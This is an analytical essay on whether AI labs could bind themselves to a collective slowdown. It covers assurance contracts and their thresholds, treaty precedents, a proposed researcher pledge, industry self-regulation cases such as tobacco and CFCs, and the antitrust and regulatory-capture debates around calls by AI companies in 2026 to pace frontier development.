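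A contract that needs only three signatures looks easier to bring into force. With exactly three signatories, each gets 1, while the two labs outside get 6 each. A lab that sees two others sign should sign as well, since 1 is better than 0. A lab that sees three others sign should stay out, since it would get 3 by joining instead of 6. So every lab would prefer the contract to take effect without its own signature.

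This can make the lower threshold harder to reach than the higher one. Suppose the labs decide simultaneously, with no way to agree on who will stay out. In the only equilibrium where all five behave alike and anyone signs, each signs with a probability of 31 percent, and the contract takes effect only 18 percent of the time. If they decide in the open, a lab benefits from refusing early and irrevocably. Once two labs have done so, the contract needs all three remaining labs to sign, and the burden falls on them.

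The weakness of unanimity is that it gives every party a veto. Suppose slowing would cost the fifth lab 12 instead of 5. It would then lose 2 overall from a joint slowdown, so it refuses, and the other four miss out on the 5 they would each have gained. They could pay the fifth lab to sign, but it might demand most of their gains, and a lab with ordinary costs could pretend to have high ones.

They would do better to lower the threshold to four. Since the fifth lab won't sign, each of the other four is pivotal again and gets 3. The best threshold is therefore the number of labs willing to sign. The contract fails if the threshold is one higher, and a willing lab has a reason to stay out if it is one lower.

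### Paying signatories when the contract fails

Economists have mostly studied these contracts as a way to raise money. In 1989 Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed a fundraising campaign that returns every contribution if the total falls short of the project's cost. With refunds, even purely selfish people can reach an equilibrium in which they pay for the project together, because nobody risks losing money if the campaign falls short.

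But refunds don't guarantee success. Tabarrok points out that a contract everyone must sign has other equilibria in which the project fails, and that even a small cost of signing makes pessimism self-fulfilling. Suppose signing the five-lab contract costs 0.5 in legal fees and awkward questions from investors, whether or not it takes effect. If a lab thinks each of the others has a 50 percent chance of signing, the chance that all four will sign is one in 16. Signing is then worth 5/16, or about 0.31, less than the 0.5 it costs. For signing to be worthwhile, the lab would have to put each rival's chance of signing above 56 percent.

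Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, which pays the people who signed if too few others did. Suppose a foundation promises 1 to each signatory if fewer than five labs sign. Signing then gets a lab 5 instead of 0 if the other four sign, and 1 instead of 0 if they don't. Because signing is the better choice whatever the others do, which is what game theorists mean by "dominant", all five sign and the foundation pays nothing.

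The bonus overcomes pessimism about whether others will sign, but labs can still free-ride. If the contract needs only three signatures, a lab that expects three others to sign still prefers to stay out and get 6. Tabarrok shows that in this case exactly the required number sign, and the rest benefit without signing.

A bonus can also attract signatories who want the contract to fail. If every lab gave up 12 by slowing, a joint slowdown would leave them all worse off. By Tabarrok's reasoning, four labs would sign to collect the bonus and the fifth would refuse. An outsider who saw four signatures out of five might think the industry was close to an agreement, even though none of the labs wanted one.

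The guarantee also depends on the organiser knowing what the contract is worth to each party. Tabarrok considers a case where each person's valuation is private and equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum. An organiser who wants the most profit then asks for signatures from about half of a large group, and the contract succeeds only half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on LessWrong, argues that such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who are certain to value the project above some minimum.

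In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested refund bonuses on students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars to a project. Each student knew the project's value to them, between 20 and 100, but not its value to the others. Every project was worth more to the group than it cost.

| If the project missed its target | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
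|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 |
| Refund plus 20% bonus | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 |
| Refund plus 20% bonus on first-minute pledges only | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 |

Both kinds of bonus raised the success rate, and the difference between them may be due to chance. Bonuses for early pledges cost the organiser less and also changed when students pledged. Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly tended to fail, because students who had seen little cooperation in the first minute were less likely to pledge during the second. With a bonus available throughout, many students waited until the last few seconds to pledge, and some groups narrowly missed the target.

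A third of the projects still failed under the best rule, although all of them deserved funding. The students also played for small sums, earning about $26 each, and the software collected their pledges automatically. For AI labs, a sponsor would have to fund the bonuses. If a slowdown cost each of five labs $10 billion and only four signed, a 20 percent bonus could leave the sponsor owing them $8 billion. But a sponsor's willingness to take that risk could also signal to the labs that the slowdown is worthwhile, as *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) shows refund bonuses can do for good projects.

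### Treaties that wait for a quorum

A treaty that takes effect only after enough governments ratify it, or formally agree to be bound by it, is an assurance contract. Three well-known treaties set very different thresholds.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Greenhouse gas emissions | Nuclear explosions |
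| Threshold | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of world use of the chemicals in 1986 | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 44 named states |
| Who could block it | Large users acting together | The United States and Russia together | Any of the 44 |
| Time to take effect | Under 16 months | About seven years | Not in force after 30 years |

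The Montreal Protocol took effect on January 1, 1989, as its negotiators had planned. Its threshold ensured that no country had to give up the chemicals while most of the world kept using them, and it could be met without any particular country joining. The treaty also put countries that had not joined at a disadvantage, because members had to stop importing the chemicals from them.

A similar penalty would change the incentives in the five-lab contract that needs only three signatures. An outsider gets 6 and would get 3 by joining, so any penalty above 3 makes joining the better choice. Governments might impose such a penalty on AI labs by denying advanced chips to those that stay out.

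The *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UN Treaty Collection) set a threshold for both the number of countries and their share of emissions. The number of countries was easier to reach. The United States, with about 36 percent of the industrialised countries' emissions, withdrew its support in 2001. Russia had 17 percent, and the remaining countries' 47 percent was too little to meet the threshold. The treaty could then not take effect without Russia (UN News, *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*).

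Russia made use of its position. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said this would help ratification. Russia ratified in November, which started a 90-day countdown to the protocol taking effect for 128 parties, according to Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 05* (2004).

Russia, whose signature brought Kyoto into force, also had to show very little restraint. It had promised to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, but they had already fallen by about a third after the collapse of the Soviet Union. The threshold weighted countries by their emissions, regardless of how much they had agreed to cut. An AI contract that weighted signatories by their share of computing power could go wrong in the same way, because the deciding signature could come from a lab that had no plans to use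 its chips for large training runs.

### The test ban that never took effect

The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until the 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors have ratified it. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* lists 35 that have. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Ratifications by other states bring the treaty no closer to taking effect, including Tonga's in July 2026, which raised the total to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

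The negotiators had alternatives to the strict rule. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* reports that the United States would have accepted ratification by the five recognised nuclear powers and a specified number of other states. China insisted on including India, Israel and Pakistan, Russia would not join without China, and Britain also held out for the strict rule. Pakistan wanted to be sure of binding India, and several Arab states wanted to bind Israel. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations, concludes that China, Russia and Britain would all have accepted a slightly less rigid rule. But hardly anyone worked on an alternative until it was too late.

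Even so, countries have largely stopped testing. They have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. North Korea is the only country to have tested this century, most recently in September 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. President Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that he had ordered the United States to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but eleven months later it had not.

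The treaty doesn't fully explain the halt in testing. The Soviet Union, France and the United States announced halts in 1991 and 1992, before negotiations began, and *Unfinished Business* argues that those halts made the negotiations possible. The countries with the largest arsenals also had decades of test data by then and could rely more on computer simulation. But the treaty probably helped complete the halt. France and China both tested during the negotiations, and each carried out its last test in 1996, the year the treaty opened for signature.

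The harm from not bringing the test ban treaty into force has become clearer in 2026. The United States accuses Russia and China of conducting very small nuclear tests, including one in China in June 2020, and both deny it. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls the seismic evidence about the 2020 event inconclusive in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The treaty's monitoring stations are already working, but its short-notice inspections can't start until it takes effect, so inspectors can't visit the site to help settle the matter.

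American and Chinese officials have discussed the accusations quietly this year. On November 19 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps for doing so, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### A secret pledge for AI researchers

In May 2026, two months before the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, the forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed something close to an assurance contract. Individual researchers, without waiting for their companies, would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for some months if enough colleagues at every leading lab promised the same. The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to halt their work on "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules,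 because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

The plan starts with a survey that asks lab employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them. If enough would, organisers would build a secure website. Each researcher would promise to walk away for at least *K* months once at least *N* employees of each lab had signed. The post leaves both numbers open. Walking away could mean a holiday, unpaid leave, a walkout, or coming to work but refusing to do anything except safety research.

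Pledgers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the website would publish their names only if the pledge took effect. Until then it would show running totals for each lab, with the labs' names hidden. Secrecy makes signing early less risky, and people can see from the totals when the threshold is near. But a slow start could be damaging, as in the crowdfunding experiment, so organisers might do better to collect pledges privately and launch the website with a large number already signed.

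The hardest part of the trigger to meet is the requirement for *N* people at *each* lab, which lets the staff of any one lab block it. The post names seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching *N*, the chance of all seven reaching it would be 21 percent. The true figure could be higher, because events that worry staff at one lab tend to worry staff at the others, but 80 percent seems far too hopeful for some of the labs.

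Employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek would face the greatest risks. According to the post, they would face more government scrutiny, with fewer precedents for collective action and possible consequences beyond losing a job. The post also raises the question of whether a version without them would still be worthwhile. Leaving them out would make the threshold easier to reach, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign for fear of helping China catch up. That objection is weaker for a walkout of two or three months, which would use up only part of the lead Amodei thinks American companies have.

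Western researchers could also lose their jobs. Those on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The post cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere. A company would find it hard to dismiss several hundred key people at once, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023, but much easier to dismiss 20. *N* therefore affects both how much work stops and how safe the pledgers are.

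Checking identities is also difficult. The organisers need to confirm that a pledger works at a given lab without alerting the lab, but according to the post, there is probably no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. A leak could expose pledgers before enough others had signed to protect them. Weak checks would let outsiders add false names, so real researchers might walk out with far fewer colleagues than the website had shown.

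Even with perfect checks, this would not be a full contract, because nobody could make a researcher stop working and the post proposes no penalty for staying. Publishing the names would embarrass anyone who backed out, but employers would also learn whom to punish. A fund to replace lost salaries and pay for immigration lawyers might do more to make the promises credible.

A walkout might slow the labs less than its organisers hoped. One commenter suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, and estimated that the less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leaders. On that estimate, a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part. The author replied that labs are generally thought to still need their researchers, but agreed that those researchers may soon lose much of their influence.

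The post argues that the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect. A high total would show governments that many researchers would make a sacrifice to slow the race. If few signed, governments would see that they can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. But a low total would be as ambiguous as the small share of staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and companies could cite it as proof that their staff are not very worried.

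A high total would be weaker evidence of commitment if few signers expected the pledge to take effect. Suppose a researcher would lose $200,000 by walking out and thinks there is a 1 percent chance of having to. Signing then costs $2,000 on average, plus the risk of exposure. The harder the threshold is to reach, the less a signature shows about whether the signer would walk out.

### Can a call find the signatories?

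A call for a slowdown binds nobody. To turn it into a contract, drafters have to supply the parts of a complete pledge, from the promised act to the penalty, and choose the threshold at which it becomes binding. To choose the threshold, they need to know who would actually sign.

Calls provide some of this information, but it is unreliable. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's warning that people who must pay for a public good have a selfish reason to understate how much they want it. With a call, labs have a reason to overstate their support, since they can win praise for it without giving anything up. The same company might sound eager for a slowdown in an open letter and reluctant once negotiators started to discuss how much each company would give up.

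People also sign calls for reasons that would not lead them to sign a contract. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. A refusal is also an uncertain sign of what a company would do later, even though one that won't endorse a vague request seems unlikely to accept a binding one. xAI was missing in July, but Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call in September.

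A call would be a better guide for a contract's drafters if labs stated conditions, as the players in Reischmann's experiment did. Each lab would say how many named rivals would have to sign a particular contract for it to sign too. Suppose two of five labs each ask for two others, two ask for three others, and the fifth refuses under any conditions. Four labs can then sign with all their conditions met, so the drafters should set the threshold at four. These statements would not bind the labs until they signed, but a lab that gave a number in public and then refused to sign at that number would have to explain why.

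Drafters also have to act on what they learn. In June 1996 India told the other negotiators that it could not support the draft test-ban treaty. According to UNODA, one of its main objections was the rule for bringing the treaty into force. In September the UN General Assembly adopted the same text, which still required India's ratification to take effect.

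## When a common limit profits those who ask for it

A company may also be eager to sign a slowdown contract because the limit would make it money. In the two-lab table, each lab values a joint slowdown at 4 and a joint race at 2. The difference could come from a lower risk of disaster, higher profits, or both. A company that thought AI was perfectly safe could therefore have the same payoffs as one that feared disaster, and it too would call for a limit on everyone while refusing to slow down alone.

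### How a limit can pay

A company is *raising rivals' costs* when it backs a rule because the rule burdens competitors more than itself. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in 1983. Suppose a new law would require a safety test that costs each lab $50 million a year. A small lab that earns $40 million a year would close. If its customers are worth $70 million a year to a large lab, the large lab would gain $20 million a year after paying for its own test. Running the test voluntarily would cost the large lab the same $50 million without closing the small lab, so the large lab asks for the law but doesn't run the test until the law passes.

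A *cartel* is a group of competitors who agree to compete less so that they all earn more. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion a year on better models, mainly to stop customers from leaving for the other. If both cut their spending to $6 billion, each keeps its customers and saves $4 billion. A lab that cuts alone also saves $4 billion but loses business worth $7 billion. Each lab would also gain by cheating on a joint cut, since $4 billion of extra spending would win it $7 billion of business. The labs therefore need someone to enforce the cut. A government would do so for free if it adopted the limit as a safety rule, and customers would get worse models as a result.

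*Pre-emption* means accepting a mild limit to head off a harsher one. Suppose a strict law has a 40 percent chance of passing and would cost each of five companies $2 billion, so each has an expected loss of $800 million. A voluntary code would cost each company $400 million and, if all five adopted it, would lower the chance of the law to 10 percent. Each company's expected loss would then fall to $600 million. But a company that adopted the code alone might lower the chance only to 38 percent, and its expected loss would rise to $1.16 billion. Each company therefore calls for a code that covers the whole industry.

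In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett looked for evidence of pre-emption in data on the toxic chemical releases that American factories had to report. Between 1988 and 1992, releases fell faster in states where environmental groups had more members, as one would expect if firms were trying to keep those groups from demanding new laws. But those states may also have had choosier customers or tougher inspectors, so the result doesn't prove pre-emption.

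In their model, companies can pre-empt a law with voluntary limits and leave the public no worse off, because campaigning for a law is expensive. If the law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign would cost 3, voluntary limits worth 7 are just as good for the public and easier on the companies. This assumes that people can see whether the companies keep to their limits.

These motives all lead to the same call, but they should lead callers to favour different rules.

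| Motive | What the caller should favour | What the caller should resist |
|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | Licences and tests that small firms can't afford | Lighter duties for small firms |
| Cartel | Less competition between existing firms, with antitrust immunity | Outside supervision and an end date |
| Pre-emption | A code that the industry writes and polices | Penalties, and room for stricter laws later |
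| Concern about the danger | The rule that reduces the danger most, even at the caller's expense | Loopholes, including ones that help the caller |

Those who call for a limit can have several of these motives at once, and a sincere company may oppose a strict rule because it thinks the rule won't work. The best evidence of a company's motives is its choice between two rules that would reduce the danger equally but burden different companies.

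A selfish call can still produce a good rule. The economist Bruce Yandle made this point in 1983 about American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers' motives had no bearing on whether the laws were good. Likewise, if the small lab's untested model could help someone make a biological weapon, the $50 million test may be worth requiring even though the large lab profits, but the large lab's motive is a reason to keep it from writing the details.

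### Cigarettes leave television

In 1969 American cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on television and radio. They still disputed that smoking caused disease, so concern for their customers' health can't explain the offer.

The companies did have other reasons to worry. Since 1967, stations that carried cigarette commercials had also had to carry roughly one anti-smoking message for every three commercials. Early in 1969 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, proposed banning the commercials. In July Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that all nine manufacturers would stop running them at the end of the year if broadcasters agreed, and by September 1970 in any case. Time's *Tobacco* described this as close to an unconditional surrender. But the companies wanted protection from antitrust law, because competitors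 who agree not to advertise may be breaking it.

A cigarette company that stopped advertising on television by itself would have lost smokers to brands that stayed. If all nine companies left together, they would save a great deal of money, and anti-smoking messages would lose their guaranteed airtime. According to Mother Jones, Cullman also saw that launching a new brand without television would be too expensive for newcomers. The offer also headed off proposals from the broadcasting regulator and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both promised to drop them.

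Congress banned the commercials itself instead of granting the exemption. President Nixon signed the law in April 1970, and it took effect the following January. The law also contained things the industry wanted. The Schaffer Library of Drug Policy describes a Senate committee's version that stopped states from regulating cigarettes and kept the FTC from regulating print advertising until mid-1972, though an amendment shortened that delay. The companies later used the clause on state regulation to defend themselves against smokers' lawsuits, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that it blocked only some of those claims.

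The manufacturers spent about $360 million on advertising in 1970 and about $250 million in 1971. They gradually moved the money into print, billboards and promotions, and by 1975 they were spending about as much as before the ban, adjusted for inflation. Stations could still carry anti-smoking messages, and a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that they did not have to give the tobacco companies time to reply. But once the commercials ended, stations were no longer required to carry the messages, and they aired far fewer.

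Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7 percent between 1967 and 1970, while the messages were running, then rose by about 4 percent by 1973. The economist James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the messages had reduced smoking several times as much as advertising had increased it. Prices and new low-tar brands also affected sales, so the ban doesn't explain the whole rise. Keeping cigarette commercials away from children may also have had benefits that took decades to appear. In the first few years, though, the ban probably helped the companies more than it helped smokers.

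### DuPont's promise to stop

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists began to link to ozone loss in 1974. In June 1975 the company promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. DuPont itself would decide whether the evidence met that condition, and for the next 13 years it maintained that the evidence was not strong enough.

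The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont and other companies then organised against further limits, and when the threat of regulation faded after 1980, DuPont cut back its research on substitutes. But in September 1986 the industry's lobby group supported an international limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont soon backed international limits too.

American producers had good commercial reasons to prefer an international limit. A lawsuit had pushed the US government towards new rules, and if those rules applied only in the United States, American producers would have lost customers to European ones. Substitutes would also sell for several times the price of CFCs, but few customers would buy them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont saw a chance to profit from the change, but Edward Parson, who wrote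 a detailed history of ozone policy, doubts that the company had much of a lead in substitutes. There was also new scientific evidence, as researchers had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

After governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, three US senators asked DuPont to honour its 1975 promise. DuPont's chairman refused on March 4, 1988, saying the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On March 15, a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had declined over much of the Northern Hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs, aiming to finish by the end of the century. The treaty then required only a 50 percent cut.

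DuPont's old promise had not made it stop when the evidence was uncertain, but the senators could hold the company to it. By 1988 stopping had also become much cheaper, because a treaty was about to shrink the market for everyone. Whatever the industry's motives for supporting a common limit, the limit was a good one. Governments tightened it into a complete phase-out in 1990, and the ozone layer is recovering.

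### A code without penalties

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even careful companies suffered when others had accidents. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that firms in an industry often share the costs of failing to regulate themselves, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others.

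In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made all its members adopt Responsible Care, a programme with over 100 management practices but no pollution targets. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year. The association did not require outside checks and had never expelled a member for falling short.

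King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members were large, so they owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for a facility of that size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme.

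King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recalls that members were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly than other firms. Some later estimates suggest that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to output, by 7 to 9 percent compared with other plants, while the average plant was cutting its own by 6 percent a year.

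King and Lenox propose that this happened because members faced no penalty for joining and doing little. Membership made clean and dirty companies look alike, so a dirty one could benefit from the programme's good name and use it as a defence after an accident. Other scholars had expected embarrassment in front of fellow executives and the exchange of good practice to be enough without penalties.

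Antitrust law was part of the problem, because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint code. But the association could have hired outside inspectors. After the research appeared, the association introduced third-party verification and a system for disciplining members. King reports that members then became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. An industry pact to slow AI would need both measures from the start, since the public can observe a lab's training runs less easily than a factory's emissions.

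### What antitrust law forbids

An agreement to slow AI is legally risky because it resembles a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as *illegal per se*, condemning them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might treat a coordinated pause the same way.

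A good motive may not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient if an agreement was meant to prevent a catastrophe that would mainly harm people outside the market. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

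Felstead compares the legal risk of different versions of Alaga and Schuett's plan for labs to pause when a model fails a safety test. The risk is small if each lab decides for itself. It is larger if all the labs hire the same auditor, because one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work. A formal agreement is the riskiest, because a plaintiff would use the same features that make a pause credible, such as binding commitments, inspection and penalties, to prove that an agreement exists.

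Antitrust law makes vague calls for a slowdown safer than exact pledges. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1961, companies have been largely free to petition the government together, even for a law that would harm their competitors. A company takes more legal risk when it publicly tells a rival exactly what it will do if the rival does the same. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a maker of newspaper coupon inserts, which had used a conference call with investors to describe the terms on which it would end a price war with its only competitor. A lab would need careful legal advice before announcing all six parts of a complete conditional pledge, but not before asking Congress to slow everyone down.

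A company that says "we cannot do this alone" may mean that it cannot sign a binding pause with its rivals without permission, which is a real legal risk. It may instead mean that it cannot slow down unless its rivals do. That is a business judgement, because antitrust law lets any company slow down by itself. The judgement may be right, because of leakage and lost leads, but an antitrust waiver would not change it.

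The FTC made a similar distinction when cigarette makers again sought antitrust immunity, as part of a national settlement over the harms of smoking. Its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told Congress that the basic question was whether the companies needed to collaborate to carry out the settlement's terms or could comply separately. He thought any exemption should cover only conduct that required collaboration. The agency's staff had earlier warned that immunity could raise the industry's profits substantially, and expected about two-thirds of the extra revenue from closer coordination to go to the manufacturers.

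By that test, a lab needs no exemption to admit outside evaluators, publish its safety test results or delay its own model, though it may need one to agree with other labs on a common training limit. It can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, in which officials say whether they would challenge a specific plan. A company that blames antitrust law for its inaction but never submits a plan is probably using the law as an excuse.

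### The banks that left

Banks faced this problem in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 with 43 members and grew to more than 140. Each member promised to bring the emissions it financed to net zero by 2050 and set its own interim targets. In 2022 Republican state attorneys general began investigating the largest US members, and Republicans in Congress later accused financial groups of forming a climate cartel. The six biggest US banks left between December 2024 and January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office. Banks in several other countries followed, and the alliance closed in October 2025.

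No court had ruled that the alliance broke the law, but the investigations made membership legally risky. The risk came from belonging to the group rather than from having a target, so a bank that left only to avoid lawsuits could have kept its own goal, as several said they would. Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 goal for the emissions it financed about two months after leaving. Perhaps it had wanted the goal only while its rivals had similar ones, or perhaps it no longer wanted it at all, but in either case antitrust law was not the only obstacle.

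### The subscribers' lawsuit and the waiver

Amodei raised the antitrust problem when he called for pacing on September 12, 2026. He wrote that the government did not have to join talks between the labs but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the four want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that the heads of the other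 three companies publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them.

The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that all four companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's responsibility with collective restraint, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The July staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, helped employees learn where their colleagues stood. The plaintiffs cite it as evidence for their conspiracy claim because it acknowledged the pressure on companies not to slow down alone.

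To win, the subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Courts don't normally infer one just because competitors say or do similar things, and the September endorsements set no date, limit or penalty. This lack of detail makes a call poor evidence of either a cartel or future restraint. But defending such a case takes money and time, and the prospect of more lawsuits could discourage companies from turning a call into anything more specific.

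Trump administration officials were hostile to an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, stressing that this was his personal opinion, said that a company asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off all his alarm bells (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That is much more than Amodei's waiver, which would let labs discuss a pause without clearly letting them agree to one. Some senators had tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

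For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether safety agreements between AI companies need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that existing law could handle such agreements but guidance from the agencies would help. Several recommended business review letters or similar opinions. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that letting agencies weigh safety against competition would conflict with the engineers' case. The Chamber chose the panel and didn't count the answers, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

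Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks the labs have more room to work together on safety than one would think from the argument over a waiver. Felstead is more worried about a pause itself, and wants the agencies to explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

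### The charge of capture

Other critics suspected the AI companies of regulatory capture well before Sacks accused them of it in September. When Amodei proposed compulsory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

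In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a more careful version of the charge. He believes Amodei means what he writes, but argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which is winning the race and would like the government to require practices it already follows. On this account, capture can happen without anyone lying, because the head of a company can sincerely worry about AI and still find the dangers his company handles well more urgent than the ones it handles badly.

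EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) lists further benefits for the big labs. A slowdown could put off stricter legislation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Costly safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller and Chinese companies from catching up. The labs could spend less on new models and earn more from the ones they have, and a pause would give them a respectable explanation if progress was slowing anyway.

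The companies do stand to benefit in these ways, but no single selfish motive explains everything they did. A desire to raise rivals' costs would explain why Anthropic wanted a freeze that preserved its lead. It doesn't easily explain why the companies trailing Anthropic agreed, unless all four expected the burden to fall on outsiders. Chip export limits would burden Chinese companies, but a limit on the largest training runs would mostly restrain the four companies themselves.

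A cartel would benefit all four, so it explains their agreement better. But Altman's reply fits this theory poorly, since companies forming a cartel would want immunity before they started work. The promise to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees also fits poorly, because evaluators might discover that the companies were using safety as a pretext. Karpf answers that evaluators who depend on the companies will not be much of a check, because they have a reason to please a company that pays them, and to seek a job there if they earn far less than its staff. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

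Pre-empting a strict law makes most sense when one is likely to pass. In September 2026 the president was rejecting calls for regulation, so a bill like Sanders's posed little immediate threat to the companies. They may have been thinking about later governments, or about how the public would react to the next accident. But a company that wanted only to avoid federal rules could have stayed quiet and let the White House block them.

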